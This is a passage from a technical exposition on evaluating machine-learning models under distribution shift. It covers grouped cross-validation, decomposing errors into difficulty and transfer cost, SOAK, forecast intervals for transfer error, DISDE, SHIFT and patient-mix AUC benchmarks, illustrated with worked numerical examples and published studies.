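| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Leaving out sources was more accurate for all four classifiers, though only slightly for the transformer. With only five sources, these averages are uncertain. The residual network's average of −0.006, for example, has a standard error of about 0.06. The estimates are also likely to be somewhat pessimistic, because they come from models trained on three sources, while the final model trains on four.

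The ten-site example has the same weakness. If site effects and noise are normal, the cross-validation error has a standard deviation of about 0.14 when the folds are sites and 0.045 when they are random. The larger figure is the honest one for predictions at new sites, since the data contain only ten examples of a site. Baygin and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

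N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here N is the number of cases, m is the number per site, and ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same site, which is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The 1,000 cases estimate the overall average only as precisely as 48 independent cases would. Repeating the random split many times would give a very stable estimate of 1.01, but that estimate would still be wrong for a new site.

Ordinary cross-validation error is the right baseline if future cases will come from the same ten sites. Leaving out whole sites would then overstate the error by 0.27, and an analyst might conclude that the model had improved on the new data. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, derive a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation suits correlated data and a correction for when it does not. Ordinary cross-validation can be unbiased if new cases have the same correlation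 with the training data as held-out cases do. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the approach to classification and uses it to approximate the bias for deep learning models.

### Is a new site a new sample or a new population?

The difference of 0.265 counts as shift if the analyst treats cases as the units drawn from P, and as sampling if the units are sites. If the units are cases, P is a mixture of the ten known sites, so random folds estimate the risk on P correctly and an eleventh site is a different population. If the units are sites, P includes every site that might have joined the study, so an eleventh site is an ordinary draw from P and random folds underestimate the risk.

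Researchers have debated the same question for datasets in which each patient contributes many records. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that test data should relate to training data as they would in clinical use. For diagnosing new patients, they recommend keeping all of a person's records in the same fold. Their reviewers responded in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017).

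Little models each record as an independent draw from a mixture of people. Under this model, random folds all have the same distribution and ordinary cross-validation is valid, but leaving out a person makes the training and test distributions differ. In speech data from people with Parkinson's disease, he found this difference for every person on the feature he examined, while successive records from one person were almost uncorrelated.

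Both observations would also hold in the ten-site example, where each left-out site has a different average from the rest and cases within a site are independent once its average is fixed. Leaving out sites still gives the right error for a new site, because a new site would differ from the others in the same way. Across the population of sites, two cases from the same site still have a correlation of 0.2. Little's evidence therefore supports using random folds to estimate error for people already in the data, but not for new people.

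His other objections are stronger. Leaving out people gives highly variable estimates in small studies, and it does not correct for confounding. If all the healthy participants are younger than the ill ones, a model that detects only age will still appear to detect illness. He suggests running both kinds of cross-validation and investigating any large discrepancy.

Saeb and colleagues reply that, in a small dataset split into random folds, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length, because nose length would identify people whose records are in both the training and test data. They concede that holding out all of a person's records may still give too optimistic an error estimate, since the developers have seen the whole dataset while choosing settings.

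Varoquaux expresses the choice in terms of a variable Z that identifies the person. For a model that diagnoses new people, the relevant measure is the expected error averaged over Z, so each person's records must stay together in either the training or the test data. Forecasting the course of a known patient's disease requires the expected error given Z, so the model should be trained on data that include the patient's earlier records and tested on later ones.

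The intended use therefore determines which error to estimate, but a particular new site may still not belong to the same population as the old ones. Ten university hospitals may be a poor guide to a rural clinic, even if the analyst treats sites as the unit. The analyst can at least check whether the error at the new site is unusual given the variation between sites. In the example, if site effects are normally distributed, nearly one new site in five would have an error of 1.5 or more, so an error of 1.5 would not be unusual. Fewer than one in a hundred would have an error of 3.0 or more, so an error that large would suggest a change beyond the usual variation. These calculations are rougher when the analyst must estimate the variation from ten sites, and a later section describes forecast intervals for this purpose.

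The same data would help whichever unit is chosen. Unlimited cases from the ten original sites would leave the expected error at a new site at 1.275, and unlimited sites would lower it only to 1.25. With ten cases from the new site, using their average as the prediction would lower it to 1.10.

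## Comparing with models trained on the new population

The same-subset comparison measures how much worse models trained on P do on Q than on P. A large difference can arise because the models transfer badly or because Q is harder for any model. For example, if blood pressure fluctuates more among a new clinic's patients, even a model trained at that clinic will make larger errors. An analyst with enough outcomes from Q can check whether Q is harder by training models on Q as well.

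### Difficulty and transfer cost

Let Err(P→Q) be the expected error on Q of a method trained on n cases from P, and define Err(P→P) and Err(Q→Q) in the same way, with the same n. Then

Err(P→Q) − Err(P→P) = [Err(Q→Q) − Err(P→P)] + [Err(P→Q) − Err(Q→Q)].

The left-hand side is the average difference that the same-subset comparison estimates. The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, or how much larger the method's error is on Q than on P when it is trained and tested on the same population. The second bracket is the extra error on Q from training on P instead of on an equally large sample from Q.

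With unlimited data, the rule that predicts one blood pressure for everybody has a risk of 400 at the original clinic and 600 at the specialist centre, where half the patients have hypertension. A one-number rule fitted at the centre would predict 140 instead of 130 and have a risk of 500. So 100 of the increase is difficulty (500 − 400) and 100 is transfer cost (600 − 500). At the second clinic, where the cuffs read 10 points too high, the risk of the rule with one number per diagnosis rises from 100 to 200. Refitting that rule to the second clinic's readings would bring its risk back to 100, so the whole increase is transfer cost.

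Prediction at the specialist centre is no harder with the rule that uses one number per diagnosis, so difficulty depends on the method as well as the population.

The two parts can have opposite signs. In the least-squares example, with 20 features and 80 training cases, suppose Q differs from P only in its noise variance, which is 1.3 instead of 1. The expected error of a model trained on P rises from 1.339 on P to 1.639 on Q, an increase of 0.300. A model trained on Q would have an expected error on Q of 1.3 × (1 + 20/59) = 1.741. The difference in difficulty is therefore 0.402 and the transfer cost is −0.102. Models trained on P predict Q better than models trained on Q do, because the coefficients are the same and the outcomes in P are less noisy.

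The table adds three other changes to Q. The changed coefficients again have ‖δ‖² = 0.10.

| Change in Q | Err(P→Q) | Err(Q→Q) | Same-subset difference | Difficulty | Transfer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1.3 | 1.639 | 1.741 | 0.300 | 0.402 | −0.102 |
| Changed coefficients | 1.439 | 1.339 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Doubled feature variance | 1.678 | 1.339 | 0.339 | 0 | 0.339 |
| Changed coefficients, noise variance 0.8 | 1.239 | 1.071 | −0.100 | −0.268 | 0.168 |

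In the last row, training on Q instead of P would cut the error on Q from 1.239 to 1.071. An analyst who looked only at the models trained on P might see no reason to retrain, because Q is easier to predict and those models do better on it than on P.

Transfer cost can be positive even when the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both populations. When only the feature variance doubles, for example, the coefficients stay the same, but models trained on Q do better because more widely spread features allow more precise estimates. With 800 training cases instead of 80, this transfer cost shrinks from 0.339 to 0.026.

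### Matching the sample sizes

To estimate both parts, the analyst trains models on each dataset:

1. Divide the original data and the new data into K folds each.
2. For each fold number, train one model on n cases from the other folds of the original data and another on n cases from the other folds of the new data.
3. Test the model trained on P on the held-out folds of both datasets. Test the model trained on Q on the held-out fold of the new data.
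4. Average the losses over the folds to estimate Err(P→P), Err(P→Q) and Err(Q→Q), and subtract.

If one dataset is larger, the analyst draws a random subset of its training cases to match the size of the smaller training set, repeats this with other subsets and averages the results. The two training sets should match only in size, because balancing them by outcome or by patients' age would remove part of the shift that the comparison is meant to measure.

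If the training sets are not matched in size, a small new dataset makes the original one look better than it is. Suppose the coefficients have changed, and the analyst has 80 training cases from P but only 40 from Q. On Q, the model trained on P has an expected error of 1.439, and the model trained on Q has one of 2.053. The model trained on P is better by 0.614, although with equal training sizes its expected error would be 0.100 higher than the other model's.

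The unmatched comparison is still useful for deciding which model to deploy today. In this example, a model trained on 80 cases from P has about the same expected error on Q as a model trained on 67 cases from Q. As the sample from P grows, each case in it replaces fewer cases from Q on average. Only about 180 cases from Q are needed to match 800 from P, and 221 to match an unlimited number.

The transfer cost is often easier to estimate precisely than the difference in difficulty, because both models predict the same new cases. A patient who is hard to predict raises both models' losses, so much of this noise cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The difference in difficulty compares losses on different cases, so it doesn't benefit from this cancellation. In the example with noisier outcomes and 800 training cases from each population, the difference between the two models'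 losses on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.56. It would be about 2.7 if each model had its own test cases. With 80 training cases, the two models' predictions differ more, and the standard deviation is 2.2 with shared test cases and 3.4 with separate ones.

### Same, Other and All

Hocking, Thibault and colleagues, in *Same/Other/All K-Fold Cross-Validation*, provide a general version of this comparison, called SOAK, with free software. The data come in S subsets, such as hospitals, years or regions, and each subset is divided into K folds. SOAK takes each fold of each subset in turn as the test set and trains three models:

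- Same trains on the other folds of the subset being tested.
- Other trains on the remaining subsets, leaving out the cases with the current fold number.
- All trains on every subset, again leaving out that fold number.

This requires 3SK model fits, or 60 for two subsets and ten folds. If the subsets are samples from P and Q and the training sets are equally large, the error of Other minus the error of Same on Q estimates the transfer cost. The error of All minus the error of Same shows whether adding the original data to the new data helps.

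SOAK does not equalise the sizes of the training sets, and this affected its results on STL10, a collection of 13,000 labelled photographs divided into subsets of 8,000 and 5,000. Hocking and colleagues fitted a penalised linear model with ten folds. Other had a significantly higher error than Same on one subset and a significantly lower error on the other, which they attribute to sample size. For the smaller subset, Same trains on 4,500 images and Other on 7,200. For the larger subset, these numbers are reversed. All had a significantly lower error than Same on both subsets, as one would expect if a single collection had been divided at random.

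The least-squares example shows the same pattern at a hundredth of the scale. With 45 and 72 training cases from identical populations, the expected errors are 1.833 and 1.392. Other minus Same is therefore −0.441 for the smaller subset and +0.441 for the larger one. Hocking and colleagues leave equal-sized training sets to future work.

Unequal training set sizes cannot explain all of the results. KMNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, which its creators divided into subsets of 60,000 and 10,000. When the test images came from the smaller subset, Other had a higher error than Same, even though Other was trained on 54,000 images and Same on only 9,000. All also had a higher error than Same, even though it was trained on the same 9,000 images plus 54,000 more, so the two subsets do differ for this linear model.

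The vowel dataset gave a similar result. It has 990 recordings of spoken vowels, with eight speakers in one subset and seven in the other. Across KMNIST and the vowel data, Other had an error rate 5 to 25 percentage points higher than Same. Hocking and colleagues conclude that the speakers are too different for a linear model to benefit from combining their data, and suggest a separate model for each speaker.

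Another possible explanation is that Same was tested on speakers who were also in its training data. Each speaker contributed 66 recordings on average, so this would happen if the folds split up a speaker's recordings. Other is always tested on new speakers, so it would then do worse even if all 15 speakers came from one population, for the same reason that random folds gave too low an error for new sites in the ten-site example. Keeping each speaker's recordings in one fold would make the comparison fair, and the SOAK software can do this.

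### When the original data still help

The original data can still be useful when the transfer cost is positive. Hocking and colleagues combined MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, with 70,000 digits from EMNIST, a related set whose images were preprocessed differently. The two subsets are the same size, so Other minus Same needs no correction for size. With the linear model, this difference was 37 to 39 percentage points.

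A convolutional neural network, a method designed for images, greatly reduced the difference. Its error on MNIST was 1.2% when it was trained on MNIST and 7.0% when it was trained on EMNIST. Training on both sets gave a lower error on MNIST than training on MNIST alone (p = 0.017). On EMNIST, the improvement from training on both sets rather than EMNIST alone was too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.18).

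The regression with changed coefficients shows when to expect this. With 80 cases from each population, the expected error on Q is 1.439 for Other, 1.339 for Same and 1.173 for All. The pooled coefficients lie about halfway between those of P and Q, which adds about 0.03 to the error, but doubling the number of cases reduces estimation error by much more than that. With 800 cases from each population, estimation error is already smaller, so doubling the cases reduces it by less than this 0.03, and the expected error is 1.038 for All and 1.026 for Same. All and Same have the same expected error at a little over 400 cases from each population.

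### The t-test in SOAK

For each test subset, SOAK computes the difference between two models' errors on each of K folds. Hocking and colleagues apply a paired t-test to these K differences, with K − 1 degrees of freedom. They mention other tests, including the one by Bayle and colleagues, and say they chose the t-test for simplicity.

The test assumes that the K differences are independent, but with ten folds any two Same models share eight ninths of their training cases, and so do any two Other models. The risks of all the models trained on one dataset therefore tend to be high or low together. Suppose P and Q are identical and each side trains on 80 cases in the regression example. The two models' risks will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Averaging over folds removes little of this difference, and the spread between folds barely reflects it. Given enough test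 cases, the t-test will therefore give a significant result even though the populations are identical.

Such a result can still correctly describe the particular models that SOAK fitted, but it is unreliable evidence about the populations or about what the method would do with fresh training data. The number of tests adds to the problem. The 20 datasets contain 49 subsets, giving 98 comparisons with Same. If no differences existed and the p-values were accurate, about five of these comparisons would fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

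Chance differences between training sets are unlikely to explain the larger findings, such as a gap of 37 percentage points with 63,000 images on each side. They could explain a borderline result such as the one for waveform, a simulated dataset of 800 cases, where All beat Same with p-values of 0.042 and 0.136 on the two subsets. A safer analysis would repeat the procedure with separate training samples from each population and take the variation between them into account.

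### Choosing a comparison when new data are scarce

The new dataset is often too small to train a good model. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts, dealt with this by choosing among several comparisons for each dataset.

A train-to-train comparison compares the model's error on Q with its error on held-out cases from P. It needs no training data from Q, but the result includes any difference in difficulty between the two populations. A test-to-test comparison compares the model with one trained on Q, testing both on Q, and so measures the error added by training on P instead of Q. WILDS describes this as the better comparison in principle, but it requires a large training set from Q. Where no such set was available, a mixed-to-test comparison was sometimes possible, in which the baseline model is trained on a mixture of both populations and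 tested on Q.

The mixed baseline removes most of the difference in difficulty, because both models are tested on the same cases. But it tends to understate the extra error from training on P instead of Q, because the baseline model is also trained partly on P. In the regression with changed coefficients, a model trained on 40 cases from each population has an expected error of 1.373 on Q, compared with 1.439 for a model trained on 80 cases from P, so the measured gap is 0.066 instead of 0.100. SOAK's All model also trains on a mixture, but it uses every available case, so its advantage over Other reflects both a better mixture and a larger sample.

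### Forecasting the error in a new domain

Hocking and colleagues note that SOAK's results apply only to the subsets it compares, and that a later subset may follow a different pattern. *Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu, 2026) presents a method for predicting a model's performance in a population that nobody has sampled yet. Wu developed the method with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang. They define a domain as a dataset from one setting, such as one village or one group of experimental subjects. The transfer error is the average loss when a model trained on some domains predicts the outcomes in another.

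The method gives a forecast interval, a range that should contain the transfer error in the next domain with a stated probability. It assumes that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that the new one is no more likely than any other to be unusual. With 44 known domains and models trained on one domain at a time, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on each domain and test it on each of the other 43. This gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors.
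2. Sort them and take the 95th percentile as the upper limit.
3. For a two-sided interval, take the 5th percentile as the lower limit.

The guarantee comes from counting. With the new domain there are 45 domains and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. By exchangeability, the error the analyst wants to forecast is equally likely to be any of these 1,980 errors. At worst, all 88 pairs that involve the new domain have errors above the limit. The limit therefore holds with probability at least 0.95 × 1,892/1,980, or 91%. In general, with n known domains, r of them used for training, and percentile τ, the probability is at least

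τ · (n − r)/(n + 1).

For the two-sided interval, Wu proves a guarantee of (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1), which is 86% here. An earlier version of the proof guaranteed only 81% for the same interval.

The interval describes the error in one particular new domain, and domains differ, so adding more cases per domain will not shrink it to a point. Adding more domains makes the percentiles more accurate and the guarantee stronger.

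By this formula, ten sites can establish little. If the analyst trains on nine sites and tests on the tenth, as in leave-one-site-out cross-validation, then n = 10 and r = 9, and the guarantee is at most 1/11, or 9%, even if the upper limit is the largest error observed. Training on one site at a time raises the guarantee to 9/11, or 82%, but it then applies to a model trained on a single site, which most analysts would not use. The leave-one-site-out errors are still informative, but using them to make a reliable forecast for an eleventh site requires stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed site effects.

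Exchangeability may also fail, for instance if researchers run experiments where they expect large effects. Wu allows for this by bounding the ratio of how likely any dataset is as the new domain to how likely it is as a known one. If the ratio stays between 1/2 and 2, the analyst computes the upper limit under the least favourable weighting of the known domains. This limit is usually higher than before, and with 44 domains its one-sided guarantee is 0.95 × 43/48, or 85%.

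### Transferring models of risky choice

The five economists applied the method to experiments from 14 papers, in which 44 groups of subjects stated the sure payment they would accept in place of a lottery. They compared two economic theories, expected utility theory and prospect theory, with two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts from similar lotteries in the training data. Expected utility theory assumes that people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability. In prospect theory, people may also distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

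Within a domain, machine learning predicted slightly better than the theories. In ten-fold cross-validation, both machine learning methods had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 domains. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times that of the random forest.

Raw transfer errors are hard to compare because the stakes vary widely between experiments. The largest error for prospect theory was nearly $28,000. In results from 2023, the economists therefore also divided each transfer error by an error from models fitted to the target domain. The denominator for normalized transfer error is the lowest error any of the models achieves there. For transfer deterioration, it is the same model's error after refitting, so a value of 1 means refitting would not reduce the error. Wu's version uses the second ratio under the name "normalized transfer error".

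The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles over all pairs of domains. Errors are root-mean-squared, which puts them in dollars.

| Model | Transfer error | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
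| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends are almost the same, so all four methods sometimes transfer well, but the upper ends are far apart. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. In the other pairs, the random forest's error was up to 33 times as large as prospect theory's.

The difference almost disappears when the lotteries stay the same. Thirty of the 44 groups come from a single study in 30 countries; 29 of them faced the same 27 lotteries, and the other faced 23 of these. Among these 30 groups, the intervals for transfer error were nearly identical for all the methods. Liang (2025) concludes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that the economic models have an advantage precisely when prediction requires extrapolation.

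To see why, suppose that the only training case is a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, which a subject values at $3. The new lottery pays $20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $10, and the subject values it at $11. A decision tree trained on the first lottery predicts $3 for the new one. Expected utility theory, with the subject's risk aversion estimated from the first lottery, predicts about $10.90. In the real data, the random forest did worst relative to prospect theory after training on one of three domains in which all lotteries offered the same pair of prizes.

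The 30-country study also makes the exchangeability assumption questionable. If the next domain is a new experiment with its own lotteries, groups from a single study don't represent it well, yet 870 of the 1,892 pairs match two groups from that study. The economists repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one domain, and machine learning still transferred worse. Having so few domains lowered their two-sided guarantee to 65%. Liang says more empirical work is needed to establish how broadly the finding applies.

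### In-sample error in the denominator

Both ratios divide by an in-sample error, because the models fitted to the target domain are tested on the same cases. Overfitting lowers this error and so raises the ratio, even if nothing is wrong with the transfer.

The effect can be large in small samples. In the regression example with 80 cases and identical populations, a transferred model has an expected squared error of 1.339, while a model fitted to the target has an average in-sample error of 0.75. The ratio of these averages is 1.79, even though training on P instead of Q adds no expected error. When Q has a noise variance of 1.3, the ratio is 1.68, even though training on P is better than training on Q. If a method is flexible enough to reproduce its training outcomes exactly, the ratio's denominator is zero.

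The economists acknowledged that this choice biases the comparison against the transferred model, and mentioned cross-validated error as an alternative denominator. That would remove most of the bias but would not fully isolate the error due to transfer, because the domains range from 72 to 8,906 observations, so the transferred and refitted models often have very different amounts of training data.

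Overfitting probably had little effect on the lottery results. The random forest uses only the two prizes and their probabilities, so it cannot tell apart two people who face the same lottery and can do little more than learn the average answer to each lottery. Even the smallest domain has 72 answers to two lotteries, or about 36 per lottery. Learning each average from 36 answers would inflate the ratio by only about 3%. The raw transfer errors, which have no denominator, show the same pattern, with a 95th percentile about twice as high for the random forest as for prospect theory.

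## Separating changed features from a changed relationship

When the same models do worse on Q than on P, the remedy depends on what has changed. If only the distribution of features has changed, it may be enough to reweight the original data or add the kinds of cases it underrepresents. If the relationship between features and outcome has changed, the analyst will probably need outcomes from Q or additional features. Comparing the original models with ones trained on Q does not show which change occurred, because the models trained on Q can do better in either case.

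### Conditional risk and the shared distribution

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky propose a way to divide up the difference in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They call it DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. It relies on the conditional risk, which is a model's average loss on cases with one particular set of features:

r_P(x) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) | X = x ], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

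The conditional risk r_P(x) is the model's average loss on cases from P with features x, and r_Q(x) is the same average for Q. If r_P(x) and r_Q(x) differ, the relationship between features and outcome must have changed, because the features are the same in both. Averaging r_P(x) over two different mixes of features keeps that relationship fixed, so any difference between the two averages comes from the features.

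However, nobody can measure r_P(x) for features that never occur in P. If all the original patients were under 25, the original data contain no information about the model's loss on 60-year-olds. DISDE therefore compares the two conditional risks over a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

Here p and q are the densities of the features in P and Q. The shared distribution gives most weight to feature values that are common in both populations and almost none to values that are rare in either. Other definitions are possible, but Cai and colleagues found that the choice had little effect on their conclusions.

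Writing E_S for an average over the shared distribution, the change in a model's risk is

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = [E_S r_P(X) − R_P(f)] + [E_S r_Q(X) − E_S r_P(X)] + [R_Q(f) − E_S r_Q(X)].

The middle bracket is the relationship term, which compares the two conditional risks on the same mix of features. The brackets on either side are feature terms. The left one is large if the cases that P and Q share are harder than the typical case in P. The right one is large if the model does badly on cases that are common in Q but rare in P.

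In the blood-pressure example, the rule predicts 130 for everybody, and half the patients at the specialist centre have hypertension instead of a quarter. Suppose the centre's cuffs also read 10 points too high, so that both the features and their relationship to the measured blood pressure change.

| | No hypertension | Hypertension | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk on P | 200 | 1,000 | |
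| Conditional risk on Q | 100 | 1,700 | |
| Share of patients in P | 75% | 25% | 400 with the risks of P |
| Share of patients in S | 64% | 36% | 485.7 with the risks of P, 671.4 with those of Q |
| Share of patients in Q | 50% | 50% | 900 with the risks of Q |

The risk rises by 500. The relationship term accounts for 671.4 − 485.7 = 185.7 of this, and the two feature terms account for 85.7 and 228.6, or 314.3 together.

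The same 500 can be split in other ways that also add up. If the analyst changes the features first and then the cuffs, the features account for 200 and the cuffs for 300. If the cuffs change first, the features account for 400 and the cuffs for 100. The order matters because the faulty cuffs make the rule worse for patients with hypertension and better for the others, so their effect depends on how many of each there are. When the features and the relationship both change, neither has a single true share. In this example, DISDE gives an answer between the two extremes.

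### Estimating the terms with a classifier

The analyst has no sample from S, but can imitate one by reweighting the cases from P and Q:

1. Compute the model's losses on cases from P that had no part in its training, and on the new cases from Q.
2. Pool the two sets of cases and train a classifier to tell from the features alone which population a case came from. Let π(x) be its estimated probability that a case with features x came from Q, and let α be the share of the pooled cases that did.
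3. Give each case from P the weight π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))], and each case from Q the weight (1 − π(x)) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))].
4. Take the weighted average of the losses in each dataset. These two averages estimate E_S r_P(X) and E_S r_Q(X).
5. Subtract to get the three terms, and repeat the procedure on random resamples of the data to get standard errors.

When the two samples are the same size, the weight of an original case is proportional to the probability that a pooled case with the same features came from Q. In the example, two thirds of the pooled patients with hypertension come from the specialist centre, as do 40% of those without it. Weighting the original patients by 0.67 and 0.40 gives an average loss of 485.7, as in the table.

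The procedure can also use the losses from the same-subset comparison, and the three terms then add up to the same-subset difference.

If the classifier separates the two populations perfectly, they share no cases and the decomposition is invalid. If it separates them almost perfectly, a few cases receive most of the weight and the estimates become noisy. DISDE also requires a loss that is an average over individual cases, which rules out the AUC.

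### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues trained a random forest on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, then applied it to Maryland. They left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland, so they knew in advance that the relationship between the remaining features and employment would differ. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. The relationship term accounted for 6.29 percentage points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1, and the two feature terms accounted for 0.78 and 1.35 points. When they added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

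In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The feature term for cases rare in P was 17.21 points, and the other two terms were close to zero. Adding older people to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

Cai and colleagues also tried a milder version that over-represented young people but included older ones. The feature term for cases rare in P was 5.15 points, and the term for shared cases was 2.03 points. They took the increase in the shared-case term as a sign that reweighting might be enough, and reweighting did raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. But the other feature term was still more than twice as large, so the decomposition alone did not clearly point to reweighting. They acknowledge that the division between the two feature terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The distinction between features and relationship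 is more reliable.

In the satellite experiment, Cai and colleagues trained land-use classifiers on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that uses the new images without their labels to train a neural network to compute internal features that look alike in old and new images. This should in principle make the model transfer better, but it did not improve accuracy on the new images. The researchers applied DISDE to each network's internal features instead of the raw images.

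| Term, in percentage points | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Features: shared cases | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Relationship | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Features: cases rare in P | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total drop in accuracy | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN made the internal features more alike across the two periods, but the same features then corresponded to different land uses in each period. Both networks had the same images and labels, so the split differs only because the networks represent images differently. As in the example of the missing contrast dose, whether the relationship has changed depends on which set of features is used.

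### Estimation error in the feature terms

DISDE takes the fitted model as given, so it does not separate out estimation error that is larger on Q than on P. In the least-squares example with doubled feature variance, the two conditional risks are equal for every x, so the relationship term is zero. DISDE therefore attributes the whole increase in expected error to the change in features, even though the increase shrinks as the original dataset grows. Running the decomposition on fold models of several training sizes would show the increase shrinking.

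The relationship term is similarly ambiguous because it also includes any extra error from noisier outcomes in Q. Only a comparison with models trained on Q can separate the effect of this noise from error caused by the model getting the relationship wrong.

### Subgroups with large losses

An average can hide a serious problem in one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called SHIFT that searches for such groups. The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering and the largest acceptable increase in loss. The analyst then uses one part of the data to find the subgroup where the increase appears worst, and the rest to test whether the increase there exceeds the limit. This is done once for changed features and once for a changed relationship, since the two may affect different people.

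If either test finds a problem, a second stage checks each variable, or small set of variables, to see whether a change in it alone would explain the losses across subgroups. A human expert can then investigate those that pass as possible causes.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model, trained at an academic hospital, that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Its accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower at a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, and 15.4 points lower in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading candidate explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records in different ways. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for changed features no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

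The average drop of 6.1 points did not reveal that error, and retraining theory would not have found it either. The list of candidates needs caution, though, because a variable stays on it when the test fails to rule it out, so a small dataset will produce a long list. The search for subgroups can also miss real problems. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a changed relationship in a small subgroup only 56% of the time, although it detected changed features 94% of the time.

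### Benchmarks for patient mix

Medical researchers have long faced the same question with the AUC, which they often call the c-statistic. The AUC depends on both the model and how varied the patients are. A model that ranks people by age will have a high AUC in a population aged 20 to 90 and a low one in a population aged 60 to 65, even if its predicted risks are exactly right in both. Researchers call this the effect of case mix, or patient mix.

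Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed two benchmarks to separate the effect of patient mix from that of wrong coefficients. The first is the AUC that the model would reach in the new patients if its predicted risks were correct. To compute it, the analyst draws an artificial outcome for each new patient, using the predicted risk as the probability, and calculates the AUC on these outcomes. Averaging at least 100 repetitions gives a stable value. The second is the AUC after refitting the model, with the same features, to the new patients' real outcomes.

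An analyst then has four numbers to compare:

- The change from the original AUC to the patient-mix benchmark is the effect of having different patients.
- The distance from the patient-mix benchmark to the observed AUC is the effect of the model's predictions being wrong in the new population.
- The distance from the observed AUC to the refitted AUC is what better coefficients could gain.

The patient-mix benchmark needs only the model and the new patients' features, whereas DISDE also needs the original cases. But the benchmark assumes the model was correct to begin with. An overfitted model's predictions are too extreme, which makes the benchmark too high.

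Vergouwe and colleagues demonstrated the benchmarks on an international and a North American trial of tirilazad, a drug tested in patients with traumatic brain injury. Their model predicted whether a patient would die, remain in a vegetative state or be severely disabled. The model's AUC was 0.740 in the data used to develop it, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

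Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, extended the brain-injury case to 14 new datasets. They fitted a model to data from the international tirilazad trial, using age, pupil reactions and a movement score to predict death within six months. The model's AUC in that trial was 0.71. The table shows four of the validations.

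| New data | Observed AUC | Patient-mix benchmark | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American tirilazad trial | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In the North American trial, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.74, mostly because the patients were more varied, and refitting the model would not help. In SLIN, the AUC fell by 0.03, but the benchmark fell almost as much, so the drop came mostly from the patients being more alike.

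The observed AUC fell by 0.02 in HIT II, similar to SLIN, but it should have risen to 0.77 because the patients in HIT II were more varied. Refitting the model recovers half of the 0.08 shortfall. The other half remains because the three features are less informative about death in HIT II than the model implies, and no choice of coefficients can change that. In APOE, the features are more informative than the model implies, and the model ranks patients very well, although its predicted risks are probably not extreme enough.

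In a small simulation by Nieboer and colleagues, the two effects cancel completely in the AUC. A single feature has a coefficient of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the original population, and a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the new one. The product is 3 in both, so the median AUC is 0.92 in both, although the coefficient has fallen by a third. The patient-mix benchmark is 0.96, and the gap between it and the observed 0.92 reveals the change in the coefficient. Comparing the observed AUC with the refitted AUC doesn't reveal it, because refitting a single feature leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

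They then evaluated a permutation test that other researchers had proposed for deciding whether a model is safe to transfer. The test measures only how much the AUC changes. It flagged at most 3% of the simulated datasets in which the coefficient was wrong, but 18% to 39% of those in which the coefficient was right and the patients were only more alike.

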